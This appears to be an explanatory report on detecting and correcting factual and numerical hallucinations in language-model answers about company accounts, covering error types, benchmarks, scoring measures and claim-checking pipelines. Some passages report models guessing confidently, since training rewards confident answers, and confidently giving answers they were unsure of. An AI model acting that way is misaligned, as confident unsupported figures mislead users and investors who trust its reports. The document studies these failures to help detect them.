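# Detecting and correcting factual and numerical errors in the output of large language models

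## What counts as an unsupported claim, and how a check is scored

Large language models learn patterns from very large collections of text and write answers one short piece at a time. The answers are usually fluent, but some statements in them are false or unsupported by the documents the model was working from. Researchers call such statements hallucinations. To find them, a checker splits an answer into separate statements, compares each one with evidence, and marks or repairs those that fail. Company accounts are good test material because accounting rules tie the figures to one another and US companies publish their filings.

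### One answer, four claims

Suppose an invented company publishes this table, in millions of dollars:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 840 | 903 |
| Cost of sales | 512 | 542 |
| Gross profit | 328 | 361 |

A user gives the table to a language model (the answering model) and asks how 2025 went. The model writes that revenue rose 8.1% to $903 million, gross margin was 42.0% and debt stayed stable.

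The reply contains four claims, where a claim is the smallest statement that a reader can check on its own. The table supports the revenue figure, which it lists as 903. It contradicts the growth rate, because revenue rose by 63 on a base of 840, which is 7.5%. It also contradicts the margin, because gross margin is gross profit divided by revenue, and 361 divided by 903 rounds to 40.0%. The table has no line for debt, so the claim about debt is unverifiable, meaning that the evidence neither supports nor contradicts it.

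A hallucination is a claim in a model's output that the relevant evidence contradicts or does not support. The reply contains three hallucinations by this definition.

Evidence can support a claim without stating it word for word. The figure 7.5% doesn't appear in the table, but the table would still support it. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) apply the same standard in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, where they don't count paraphrases or anything a reader can infer from the document as unsupported.

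A verdict also depends on both the claim and the evidence available to the checker. With a record of the company's borrowings, the checker can assess the debt claim, provided somebody decides how much the debt can change and still count as "stable".

### Where the figures come from

US listed companies file their accounts with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), whose *Beginners' Guide to Financial Statement* (2007) describes four main statements. An income statement shows how much a company made and spent over a period. A balance sheet shows what it owns and owes on a fixed date. A cash flow statement shows the money moving in and out of the company over a period. The fourth statement covers changes in shareholders' equity. The example table is the top of an income statement, but debts appear on the balance sheet, so the table cannot show whether the debt claim is true.

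Financial statements are useful to a checker because their figures must agree with one another. Assets must equal liabilities plus shareholders' equity. *FinVerBench* (Panda, 2026), which tests whether models can spot inconsistent accounts, adds links between statements. Net income on the income statement should match the figure that opens the operating section of the cash flow statement, and closing cash on the cash flow statement should match the cash line on the balance sheet.

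Most US public companies publish all of this once a year in a 10-K, the annual report they must file with the SEC. The audited statements and their explanatory notes appear under Item 8, according to the SEC's *How to Read a 10-K/10-Q*. The filing also carries machine-readable tags in a format called XBRL (eXtensible Business Reporting Language), each of which links a number to a standard accounting concept and a reporting period (*How Much of a Calculation-Error Rate Is Not Arithmetic*, 2026). Under rules the SEC adopted in 2018, companies put these tags in the same document that people read instead of in a separate exhibit (SEC, *Inline XBRL*). A program can use the tags to look up "revenue, fiscal 2025" without working out the layout of a page.

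### Conflict with the document and conflict with the world

A claim can conflict with a document the user supplied without conflicting with real-world facts, and vice versa. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a passage states that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, a model replies that he is a fictional character with no real address. Someone who studies summarization may call this reply a hallucination because it departs from the passage, while someone who studies general question answering may call it correct.

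So an answer can be true and still unsupported. If the example company owed $200 million at the end of both years, "debt stayed stable" would be true, but nothing in the table would support it. Maynez and colleagues found such claims in news summaries. One system correctly dated a London mayoral election to 2016, although the year was not in the article. They call such additions factual hallucinations and are willing to accept them where background knowledge improves the summary.

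Their own data are a reason for caution about that. Trained annotators read one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles, some written by journalists and some by four summarization systems, and marked every span that the article did not support. More than 70% of the summaries contained hallucinations. Most of these added material from outside the article rather than misstating what was in it, and over 90% of the additions were wrong. The systems date from 2017 to 2020 and were far weaker than current models, so the rates will not apply to current models. But it is still impossible to separate true additions from false ones by reading only the article.

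In the reverse case, an answer is faithful to a source that is wrong. Suppose the example company had booked $10 million of January 2026 sales in 2025. The table would still add up, the model's $903 million would still match it, and both would overstate revenue. Filings do contain errors. Company executives must certify a 10-K, and an independent accountant audits its financial statements, but the SEC tells investors that it "does not vouch for the accuracy" of the document. Tagging adds more errors. *Noise-Robust Financial Numerical Entity Attribute Tagging* (2026) cites earlier studies that found incorrect amounts, missing elements and sign mistakes in XBRL data. Public rule sets catch some of these, such as a negative cost or a breakdown that does not sum to its total, but neither check would catch sales booked a month early.

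Researchers have not settled on one vocabulary for unsupported claims. An older scheme distinguishes intrinsic hallucinations, which misstate what the source contains, from extrinsic ones, which add something the source does not confirm. In the example, the 42.0% margin is intrinsic and the debt claim is extrinsic. A newer scheme distinguishes faithfulness, meaning agreement with the supplied text, from factuality, meaning agreement with the world. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that the two schemes overlap and that researchers are still clarifying them.

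Researchers disagree on two points that affect what gets counted. The first is what the output should be compared with. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, want to define hallucination separately from factuality, by comparing output only with the user's input and the model's training data. By this definition, a model whose training ended in September 2023 does not hallucinate if it names Tokyo as the most recent Summer Olympics after the Paris games, because the outdated answer agrees with its training data. The distinction is useful to people who build models, since stale and invented answers need different remedies. It is much less useful to people checking answers from outside, who can seldom inspect the training data. Bang and colleagues themselves have to assume that it includes Wikipedia. Outside checkers also need to catch stale figures, since a reader can lose money by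 acting on them just as with invented ones.

The second disagreement is over claims that the evidence neither supports nor contradicts. Liu and colleagues label each claim true, false or unknown against a stated reference, with a rule for which source takes precedence when two conflict, and they count only the false claims as hallucinations. *FinSAgent* (2026), a system for answering questions about SEC filings, uses a wider definition that also includes information the retrieved evidence doesn't support. The example reply contains two hallucinations under the narrow definition and three under the wide one. The wide definition seems the better default for financial work, since an investor who reads that debt is stable will assume someone checked. Recording all three labels lets anyone recover either count. Liu and colleagues' requirement that evaluators state the reference and the conflict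 rule is worth adopting under both definitions.

### Scoring a detector

A detector is any procedure that marks claims or answers as probably wrong. To score one, an evaluator runs it on items whose correct labels are known and counts how many wrong and right items it flags. For example, a detector might check ten claims, four wrong and six right, and flag three of the wrong ones and two of the right ones.

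| Measure | Definition | Ten-claim test |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | share of real errors that the detector flags | 3 of 4, or 75% |
| Precision | share of flags that are real errors | 3 of 5, or 60% |
| False positive rate | share of correct items that the detector flags | 2 of 6, or 33% |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) | 67% |
| Accuracy | share of all items that the detector sorts correctly | 7 of 10, or 70% |

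F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either is low. It does not count the correct items that the detector did not flag.

Many detectors produce a suspicion score rather than a yes or no, and the usual measure for these is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen right one. If two wrong answers score 0.9 and 0.4, and three right answers score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the wrong answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs (all but 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A detector that guesses at random gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. AUROC averages over every possible cut-off, so it does not show how many false alarms to expect at the cut-off a user chooses.

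Evaluators need to decide whether unverifiable claims count as errors before they start counting. Suppose a detector flags the two wrong percentages in the example but passes the unverifiable debt claim. Its recall is two out of two if only contradicted claims count as errors, and two out of three if unverifiable ones count as well. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) makes the same point about whole benchmarks, where the choice of definition shapes what they measure. Panda had a similar problem while building *FinVerBench*. In 119 test items, the altered figure was on a line not included in the model's input, so no reader could have found the error. Panda relabelled those items "not enough information" and left them out of the yes-or-no scores.

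Some metrics in this literature also use precision and recall to score the answer rather than the detector, which can cause confusion. *Peut-on faire confiance aux juges ?*, by Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues, examines one that splits both the model's answer and a reference answer into small claims and compares the two sets. Precision is then the share of the answer's claims that the reference supports, and recall is the share of the reference's claims that the answer includes. If the table serves as the reference, the example reply has a precision of one in four, regardless of what any detector flags.

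### Why accuracy misleads

Accuracy works tolerably as a summary score when right and wrong items are about equally common, but test sets for error detection are often far from balanced. Panda started from the 10-K data of 43 large US companies, kept one clean set of statements for each, and created up to 46 more versions per company, each with a single figure changed. Of the resulting 1,985 items, 1,942 contain an error, so a program that flags every item scores 97.8% accuracy.

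Panda also tested a program that checks 15 accounting relationships. At its strictest setting, it flagged 52.8% of the errors and raised no false alarms on the clean statements, which is useful behaviour in a checker. Yet its accuracy was 53.8%, about 44 points below that of the program that flags everything without reading it. F1 ranks the two in the same order, with 69.1% for the rule program and 98.9% for flagging everything, because there are so few clean items that nearly any flag is correct.

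With the opposite imbalance, where few claims are wrong, a detector can score high accuracy without flagging anything. If 20 of 1,000 claims are wrong, a detector that never flags anything is 98% accurate but finds no errors. One that flags 15 of the 20 wrong claims and 30 of the 980 correct ones is 96.5% accurate. Only the second is worth running, despite its lower accuracy. Because errors are so rare, only a third of its flags are correct.

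Reporting recall alongside the false positive rate avoids both problems. Recall is the share of wrong items that a check flags, and the false positive rate is the share of right items it flags, so changing the mix of right and wrong items does not by itself change either rate. Both rates are 100% if the check flags everything and zero if it flags nothing.

Real models sometimes behave like the program that flags everything. Panda gave language models a smaller set of 43 clean and 62 altered statements, with a prompt listing relationships to check. In nine of fourteen complete runs, the model flagged between 95% and 100% of the clean statements. Panda attributes much of this to the prompt, which listed simplified subtotals that real accounts need not satisfy, and does not treat it as a fixed limit of the models. One run produced no false alarms, but with only 43 clean statements, the 95% interval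 that Panda uses still allows an underlying false positive rate as high as about 8%.

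## Which errors to expect from current models

How errors arise determines what a check needs to catch. When a model has no source to read, its errors tend to come from guessing. A model with a company's full accounts usually has the right figures available, and its errors come from picking the wrong one or combining them badly. The table lists the main kinds of error, using the invented company from the previous section, whose revenue was $840 million in 2024 and $903 million in 2025.

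| Kind of error | What the model does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Guess | supplies a fact for which it has no evidence | "Debt was $200 million" |
| Misread table | takes a figure from the wrong row or column | 2025 gross profit of $328 million, which is the 2024 figure |
| Wrong unit | gets the digits right and the scale wrong | revenue of $903,000 |
| Wrong period | mixes figures that cover different spans of time | nine months of 2025 revenue compared with all of 2024 |
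| Wrong formula | combines correct figures in the wrong way | gross margin of 66.6%, from dividing gross profit by cost of sales instead of revenue |
| Recalled figure | writes a number from its training data instead of the document's | revenue of $1.3 billion |

### Guessing, and what the published rates divide by

Training can encourage a model to guess when it does not know the answer. In *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, Voss (2026) reports that Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI argued in 2025 that training rewards confident answers but not accurate expressions of uncertainty.

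Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a refusal. A guess with a 25% chance of being right scores 0.25 points on average, while a refusal scores zero, so a model that learns from such scores should always guess. If the test instead deducts a point for a wrong answer, the same guess loses half a point on average (0.25 − 0.75). Guessing then beats refusing only when the model is more likely to be right than wrong.

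The testing company Artificial Analysis includes that penalty in its benchmark of factual questions, which models answer without documents. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original set of 6,000 questions on 42 topics, drawn from academic and industry sources. In October 2026 the company released version 1.1, which drops questions that had become too easy.

The benchmark's "hallucination rate" is easy to misread. It divides wrong answers by all the questions that the model did not answer correctly, which include wrong answers, partial answers and refusals. Questions the model got right do not enter the calculation at all. The effect is clear from two invented models that each face 1,000 questions:

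| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 800 | 100 |
| Wrong | 100 | 50 |
| Declined | 100 | 850 |
| Wrong ÷ all questions | 10% | 5% |
| Wrong ÷ answers given | 11% | 33% |
| Wrong ÷ questions not answered correctly | 50% | 6% |

Model B looks far better on the benchmark's measure in the last row, yet a third of the answers it gives are wrong.

Something similar happens on the real leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Two versions of Google's Gemini 4, Carbon and Argon, have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4%. Next, at 8%, is LFM3-1.7B, a very small model with 1.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). An even smaller model was first on an earlier edition, at 1%. Models of this size hold few facts, so their low rates most likely come from declining to answer.

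Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, at 79%, and the highest net score, at 67. If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, Fable 5.2 answered about 12% of the questions wrongly. Its hallucination rate by the benchmark's formula would then be about 57%, because it gave wrong answers to about 12 of every 21 questions it didn't answer correctly. Gemini 4 Carbon has a hallucination rate of 4.2% and, by Voss's account, answered at least 45% of the questions correctly, so it answered at most 2.3% of all questions wrongly.

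Leaving partial answers aside, these figures imply that about 13% of Fable 5.2's answers are wrong, and at most 5% of Gemini 4 Carbon's. Both models should do better on everyday questions, since the benchmark favours difficult ones. Accuracy is also rising quickly. Artificial Analysis at one point listed GPT-5.5's 57% as the best score on the original, easier question set.

A newer model may guess more than its predecessor. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 (a report on the model's tests and behaviour), Anthropic reports that the model declines factual questions less often than Mythos 5 did. It gives more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score is slightly lower. A confident tone is also an unreliable sign that an answer is correct. Anthropic found "a surprising number of cases" in which Claude Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure about.

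Developers also count errors in different units. Aigazine's report on OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2 lists errors in 0.8% of claims and at least one major error in 5.8% of responses. Much of that gap is expected, because a response contains many claims. If each claim had an independent 0.8% chance of being wrong, a response with ten claims would contain an error 7.7% of the time.

Users of GPT-6 Astra may also get worse results than OpenAI's published scores, depending on the effort setting, which is roughly how much computation the model spends on an answer. Fortune (2026) noted that the published scores are "the maximum at any effort". Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, told the magazine that the system card does not always properly explain how OpenAI ran its evaluations.

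### Recovering figures from real filings

A model has less need to guess when it has a source to read, but it can still take the wrong figure. Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens with 10-K filings from 2024 in *FAITH*. They took sentences from the section in which management discusses the year's results, blanked out one figure at a time, and asked models to restore it. Each model received the section's tables, the sentence introducing each table, the sentences on either side of the gap, and a hint about whether to give a percentage or an amount.

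An answer counted as right if it had the correct unit and matched the original after both were rounded to the coarser precision, so "$1,230 million" and "USD 1.23 billion" would match.

Finance experts sorted 300 of the figures, from nine companies, by difficulty. A model could copy most of them from a single table cell. Some needed a calculation on one item across periods or categories, such as revenue growth, and others needed two items, such as a margin. A few needed three or more items or several steps.

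| Model | All (300) | Single cell (212) | One item compared (58) | Two items (22) | Several steps (8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95.0% | 96.7% | 91.4% | 95.5% | 75.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93.0% | 96.2% | 93.1% | 81.8% | 37.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.7% | 93.9% | 87.9% | 72.7% | 37.5% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 78.0% | 85.4% | 70.6% | 40.9% | 37.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56.0% | 66.0% | 36.2% | 31.8% | 0.0% |

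All five models did best on direct lookup. The last column covers only eight figures, so 37.5% means three right answers and 75% means six. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and their developers have since released much stronger ones, so the table is a better guide to which tasks are hard than to how often a current model fails.

Zhang and colleagues also ran a larger test, with 2,406 figures from 453 companies. Claude Sonnet 4 restored 95.6% of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro 91.9% and GPT-4.1 89.2%. Some of the remaining errors probably involve figures that could not be recovered from the context. The researchers kept a figure only if those same three models all judged that the context was enough to recover it. When they compared this filter with human labels, 11 of the 287 figures that passed (3.8%) were not recoverable. That share is close to Claude Sonnet 4's entire error rate of 4.4%. The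 filter may also have removed figures that these models find difficult, which would raise their scores.

The breakdown by difficulty is less trustworthy in the larger test, because the models that answered correctly chose each figure's category by vote, and Claude Sonnet 4's scores by category don't add up to its overall score.

One of the most common errors was giving a number at the wrong scale, such as "$150" for "$150 million". Without these errors, Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy in the larger test would have been 57.7% instead of 37.0%.

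Errors of reasoning are harder to spot. In one filing, a property fund bought a 90% interest in a venture, which bought a shopping centre for $62.1 million. The models had to supply a missing figure, the price of the fund's interest. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 took 90% of $62.1 million and answered $55.9 million, but the filing gives $20.2 million, because debt paid for most of the shopping centre. A table lists an 18.1% share of that debt as $7.2 million, so the whole debt was about $40 million. That leaves about $22 million of equity, 90% of which is roughly $20 million. Of the models tested, only Gemini 2.5 Pro worked this out. The wrong answer correctly multiplies two numbers that appear in the text, so checking only the arithmetic would not reveal the error.

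### Wrong periods, units and formulas

Models from 2026 still make this kind of mistake. *Are the Financial Reasoning from LLMs Credible?* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces FinIndices, a benchmark built from the accounts of 829 listed companies that report under Chinese accounting rules. A model gets complete financial statements and has to calculate measures such as free cash flow or inventory turnover. Some answers are a single value, while others are a table with an average of 7.75 values, for which the model scores only if every value is right. Tong and colleagues tested models with and without the formulas in the prompt.

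| Model | One value, with formula | One value, without | Table, with formulas | Table, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.6% | 64.9% | 70.7% | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.5% | 65.8% | 65.6% | 38.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 77.3% | 60.9% | 66.9% | 34.2% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 78.5% | 58.2% | 72.8% | 34.0% |

A table fails if even one value is wrong, so table scores are lower than the share of values that are right. If errors were independent, Gemini 3.1 Pro's 70.7% would mean about 96% of its values were right, and its 38.2% would mean about 88%. This conversion is rough because errors are often linked, since a wrong formula usually makes the same measure wrong in every period.

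Tong and colleagues take the drop without formulas as evidence that models lack accounting knowledge. Some of the drop may instead come from differing definitions, because many financial ratios have more than one accepted formula and the benchmark accepts only one. For example, analysts calculate inventory turnover from either the closing balance or the average of the opening and closing balances. Whatever the cause, users can avoid many of these errors by putting the formula in the prompt.

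The answer key also shows signs of errors. Three experts audited the test questions, and all three agreed on only 484 of 655. In a worked example about operating expenses, the published components add up to 3,918.49 (in units of 10,000 yuan), but the listed answer is 3,606.24. Tong and colleagues mention a netting adjustment but don't specify it. They describe no expert audit for a separate set of table questions, on which Gemini 3.1 Pro scored only 26.6% when prompted with formulas. Faulty reference answers could explain much of that shortfall. The comparison between prompts with and without formulas is more reliable than the absolute scores, because both are graded against the same answers.

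Many of the mistakes involve time periods. The interim reports in FinIndices give income and cash flow from the start of the year, so a model has to subtract the nine-month figure from the annual one to get the fourth quarter. To get the twelve months ending in June 2025, it has to add the first half of 2025 to the whole of 2024 and subtract the first half of 2024. For one company's selling expenses, that is 2.79 + 4.96 − 2.24 = 5.51 million yuan. Some questions leave out a report that the calculation needs. The model should then say that there is not enough information, rather than give the annual figure, which covers a different period.

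Models can produce a believable but wrong number by using data from the wrong period. In one table, a model needed to calculate the change in a company's net assets since the same quarter a year earlier, but it compared with the balance at the start of the year and reported −3.25% instead of −4.22%. Smaller models, with around 35 billion parameters, also had trouble converting units. One misplaced a decimal point and wrote −1,936.82 instead of −19,368.16.

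Tong and colleagues argue that producing a table leads models to take shortcuts that they avoid on single questions. The evidence for this is weak. Their paired examples compare the same kinds of measure at different companies, so one calculation may have been harder than the other.

### Figures recalled from training

A model can also ignore the document and write a figure it picked up in training. The clearest evidence comes from *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (Li and Liu, 2026), which studied one small model, the seven-billion-parameter Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2. Li and Liu fine-tuned it, meaning they trained it further on a narrower set of examples. They trained one version on 1,000 synthetic examples of financial writing tasks, and another on the same examples plus 500 finance questions and 2,000 calculations.

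The original model and both tuned versions then summarized the same 240 texts. Of these, 160 were synthetic and 80 came from real 10-Ks, and half contained no absolute amounts. Li and Liu sorted unsupported content into three levels by how hard it is to detect, and measured the share of summaries with each:

| Level | Example | Original model | Tuned on writing | Tuned on writing, questions and calculations |
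|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overt: an amount with a currency | "USD 1.3 billion" | 5.4% | 82.5% | 90.8% |
| Covert-explicit: an amount without a currency | "1011 million" | 3.3% | 34.6% | 45.8% |
| Covert-implicit: a claim about quantity without an amount | "maintained stable debt levels" | 17.9% | 3.8% | 13.3% |

The abstract gives 98% where the results tables give 90.8%.

These rates come from a pattern-matching program, and two people checked its results on 200 summaries. Where both people agreed, the program missed 1.1% of the invented currency amounts but wrongly flagged 13.0% of the summaries that had none. It missed nearly half the cases at the other two levels, so the tuned models' rates there are probably too low. The original model's rates are probably too high, since Li and Liu attribute nearly all of the overt flags on its summaries to amounts copied correctly from 10-Ks, and most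 of the covert-implicit flags to accurate paraphrase.

One of the real excerpts gives a company's data centre revenue growth as 142% and contains no dollar amounts. The original model kept the 142% and added no figures. The version tuned on writing gave revenue of USD 1.3 billion, growth of 13% and operating cash flow of USD 1038 million.

Two tuned versions of a model each repeated a stock figure in summaries of unrelated texts. "USD 3.3 billion" appeared in 37% of the summaries from the version tuned on writing, and "USD 1011 million" in 50% of those from the other. The original model never produced either figure. Li and Liu call this error template injection. A checker can look for it by comparing summaries of different documents, because asking about one document again might return the same wrong figure.

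The version with the calculations was also trained on three and a half times as many examples as the version tuned only on writing. To separate the effects of quantity and content, Li and Liu trained a control on 3,500 examples of financial writing tasks alone. The control invented currency amounts in 64.6% of summaries, compared with 90.8% for the version trained on questions and calculations as well. They conclude that adding the questions and calculations made the problem worse.

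But the control was faulty. On all 27 synthetic texts that Li and Liu inspected, it repeated a single sentence until it ran out of space, which left little room for inventions. They maintain that this does not affect the comparison with 90.8%, but if it lowered the control's 64.6%, it exaggerated the difference. The evidence that tuning raised the rate of invented amounts from almost zero to more than 80% is much stronger than the evidence that the calculations did further harm.

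Results from one small model show that financial fine-tuning can badly damage a model's ability to leave out figures it does not have, but not how common the problem is. The stock figures depend on the training examples, and Li and Liu accept that larger models may behave differently. Fine-tuning can also improve performance on other tasks. Tong and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model on 6,301 worked solutions, and its accuracy on single values without formulas rose from 47.9% to 56.5%. Those solutions showed how to derive an answer from the statements, while Li and Liu's calculation examples did not show when to leave a number out. Li and Liu recommend testing any financial model before use on texts that contain no absolute amounts, because any amount in the output must then be invented.

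## Splitting an answer into claims and finding the evidence

An answer can mix right and wrong statements, so a checker first splits it into claims and then looks for evidence on each one.

### Making each claim stand alone

The model could have worded its reply about the invented company, here called Acme, more loosely: "It grew 8.1% to $903 million. Gross margin was 42.0%, and debt stayed stable." The first sentence leaves out the company, the measure and the period, and a search for "gross margin was 42.0%" could return any company's accounts. The splitter, usually a language model given instructions and examples, adds the missing details from the user's question and the surrounding text.

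| Words in the answer | Claim to check |
|---|---|
| "It grew 8.1%" | Acme's revenue rose 8.1% from fiscal 2024 to fiscal 2025 |
| "to $903 million" | Acme's revenue in fiscal 2025 was $903 million |
| "Gross margin was 42.0%" | Acme's gross margin in fiscal 2025 was 42.0% |
| "debt stayed stable" | Acme's total debt was about the same at the end of fiscal 2025 as a year earlier |

*NewsBench* (2026), which tests AI answers about the news, sets four conditions for a good claim. It must make sense on its own, be specific enough to check, contain only one assertion, and keep the answer's meaning without adding or omitting anything. These conditions can conflict. The splitter had to add words to make the debt claim checkable, but those words may have changed its meaning, since "stable" may have referred to something else in the answer, such as debt relative to profit.

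Claimify, the system presented in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025), usually puts inferred words in brackets, as in "[Acme's] debt stayed stable [in fiscal 2025]". If a sentence has several readings and the context doesn't show which is right, Claimify extracts no claims from it. For example, "AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B" could mean both fields at both companies or one field at each. A checker that skips such sentences should show them to the user, who may otherwise assume that they passed the check.

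### From FActScore to current systems

Most current systems build on a method from 2023. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, had language models write biographies of 183 people and checked them against Wikipedia. An average ChatGPT sentence contained 4.4 pieces of information, and 40% of its sentences mixed supported and unsupported ones, so a single verdict per sentence would have hidden a lot. They therefore split each biography into "atomic facts", short sentences with one piece of information each, and calculated:

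score of an answer = supported facts ÷ all facts in the answer

A model's score is the average over its answers, excluding refusals. ChatGPT scored 58% at the time, and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, scored 71%.

The score has limits that matter for finance. A model can raise it by stating fewer facts. The formula also gives every fact equal weight and assumes that the source does not contradict itself. Wikipedia biographies are roughly consistent, but company filings often contradict each other because companies revise earlier figures.

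SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), which Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024, extended the method to other subjects and searched the web for evidence on each fact. It also added steps after the split to replace vague references and drop facts irrelevant to the question. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) notes a criticism by Song and colleagues that the relevance step also discards many verifiable claims. Their system, VeriScore, extracts only verifiable claims and keeps details of time and place attached to them.

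Metropolitansky and Larson compared these systems with Claimify on answers from Microsoft Copilot, using the same GPT-4o model to run each one:

| System | Extracted claims that follow from the answer | Checkable information captured | Uncheckable information left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 96.6% | 87.4% | 26.2% |
| VeriScore | 99.2% | 56.1% | 96.9% |
| Claimify | 99.0% | 87.6% | 88.8% |

SAFE extracted nearly everything, including opinions, while VeriScore missed almost half of the checkable information. Claimify had the best balance, though its developers also designed the test. For financial answers, missing a claim is worse than extracting an opinion, because an extra opinion only wastes a search, while a checker will never find an error in a claim it did not extract.

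Newer systems also search less. *EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to group related claims, search only when its confidence about a group is low, and reuse what it finds. The model made about 3 searches per answer, compared with 36 for FActScore and 107 for SAFE. The reduction should be large for company accounts, where one income statement can be used to check many claims.

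### Six types of financial claim

*FinGround* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) sorts the claims in financial answers into six types, each with its own check. The last column gives each type's share of 4,847 claims from answers by GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo.

| Type | Example | Check | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical | "Revenue was $903 million in 2025" | match the figure to a table cell | 31.2% |
| Temporal | "Revenue fell in the third quarter" | extract the period and compare it with the evidence | 18.7% |
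| Entity-attribute | "The finance chief is Jane Smith" | find the name and match it to the role | 14.3% |
| Comparative | "Revenue rose 8.1%" | recompute the change | 16.8% |
| Regulatory | "SEC Rule 10b-5 requires this" | look up the rule in a database of regulations | 5.2% |
| Computational | "Gross margin was 42.0%" | work out the formula, find the inputs and recompute | 13.8% |

Comparative claims compare figures across periods or companies, while computational claims give a new measure calculated from several figures. Checking either kind requires arithmetic, so the checker has to find every input instead of searching for the claimed figure.

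Guo and colleagues also tested other numbers of types. Their detector's F1 was 87.1% with three types (numerical, textual and derived), 91.4% with six and 91.7% with ten. The gain from three to six was statistically significant (p < 0.01), but the gain from six to ten was not (p = 0.23).

This is probably because Guo and colleagues put claims in different types when they needed different checks. Splitting a type further helps little if both halves get the same check. Finer types are also harder to apply, and an early version with twelve types reduced agreement between annotators. The test used English-language US filings, so a checker for other documents may need different types.

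### Choosing the evidence

Someone has to decide which source counts as evidence before checking starts. When the answer is meant to summarize a supplied document, that document is the natural choice. There is little text to search, but the document may not cover everything in the answer, as with Acme's debt.

A database, such as one built from XBRL tags, works well for figures with standard definitions, but it will not settle a claim about why margins rose.

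The open web covers far more subjects, but its pages conflict, change and disappear, so the same check can give different results on different days. *VeriFact* (2025) stored complete web pages so that later tests could use the same evidence.

The date of the evidence matters too. In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) checked rumours from Twitter using only news articles published within two days of each event, since later reports could reveal what nobody knew at the time. Similarly, a checker should not use an October filing to fault an answer written the previous March.

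For company figures, it makes sense to check the filing first and use the web only for claims that the filing cannot settle.

Fatahi Bayat, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *FactBench*, describe a pipeline for web evidence called VERIFY. A language model carries out four steps:

1. It splits the answer into units and labels each one as a fact, a claim, an instruction, a question, a disclaimer or another type. Only facts and claims go further.
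2. It rewrites each remaining unit so that it stands alone.
3. It writes a Google query, reads the short extracts in the results and refines the query, for five rounds.
4. It summarizes the evidence and labels the unit supported, unsupported or undecidable.

VERIFY labels incorrect content "unsupported", so this label corresponds to a contradicted claim. It labels a unit "undecidable" if the unit is ambiguous, partly correct or short of context, or if the search finds no clear evidence. VERIFY often gave this second label to units with subjective adjectives such as "solid" or "well-known". "Debt stayed stable" could therefore be labelled undecidable even if the search found Acme's balance sheet.

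Fatahi Bayat and colleagues then combine the labels into a score for the whole answer, in which an undecidable unit counts half as much as an unsupported one:

hallucination score = (unsupported + 0.5 × undecidable) ÷ √(facts and claims checked)

An answer with 16 checked units, of which 2 are unsupported and 4 undecidable, scores (2 + 2) ÷ 4 = 1. An answer four times as long with the same proportions scores (8 + 8) ÷ 8 = 2. The score therefore rises with length and is not an error rate.

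When a search finds nothing, an older system called Factcheck-GPT relies on its model's internal knowledge. In a comparison on 160 answers, 84.6% of the units that Factcheck-GPT labelled factual were right, compared with 75.1% for VERIFY, though VERIFY's results for whole answers correlated better with human judgements. Internal knowledge can help with well-known subjects, but it is unreliable for a figure that a company published last week, and it gives the user no source to inspect.

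### Matching a figure to a table cell

To check that Acme's revenue in fiscal 2025 was $903 million, a program needs to compare more than the digits:

| Part of the claim | Value | Where the filing gives it |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | Acme | cover page |
| Measure | revenue | row heading |
| Period | fiscal 2025 | column heading |
| Unit | millions of dollars | note above the table |
| Amount | 903 | the cell itself |

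The table cell contains only the amount, so a program that searched the table for matching digits would accept "gross profit was $328 million in 2025" because 328 appears in the gross profit row under 2024. FinGround avoids this error by extracting the amount, unit, period and entity from each numerical claim and matching them all against the table.

Retrieval systems usually cut long documents into short passages, which can separate a table's figures from their headings. A cut through the middle of Acme's table could leave a passage that contains only "Gross profit, 328, 361", with nothing to identify the company, the years or the unit. Many filings print the latest year first, so a checker that assumed this order would mistake 328 for the 2025 figure.

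FinGround keeps each table figure with its row and column headings and records the document, section and page for each passage. Without this step, 23% of its citations pointed to the wrong cells. Guo and colleagues succeeded on their third attempt, after a method based on text patterns failed on merged cells and a second method failed on headings with several levels.

Headings also help FinGround find the right cell for a question:

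cell score = 0.6 × similarity to the cell + 0.4 × similarity to its headings

Suppose a user asks for gross profit in 2025. It is hard to tell what the numbers 361 and 328 measure without their headings, so both might have a similarity of 0.2. If their headings score 0.9 and 0.5, the totals are 0.48 and 0.32, and the program picks 361 because its headings score higher.

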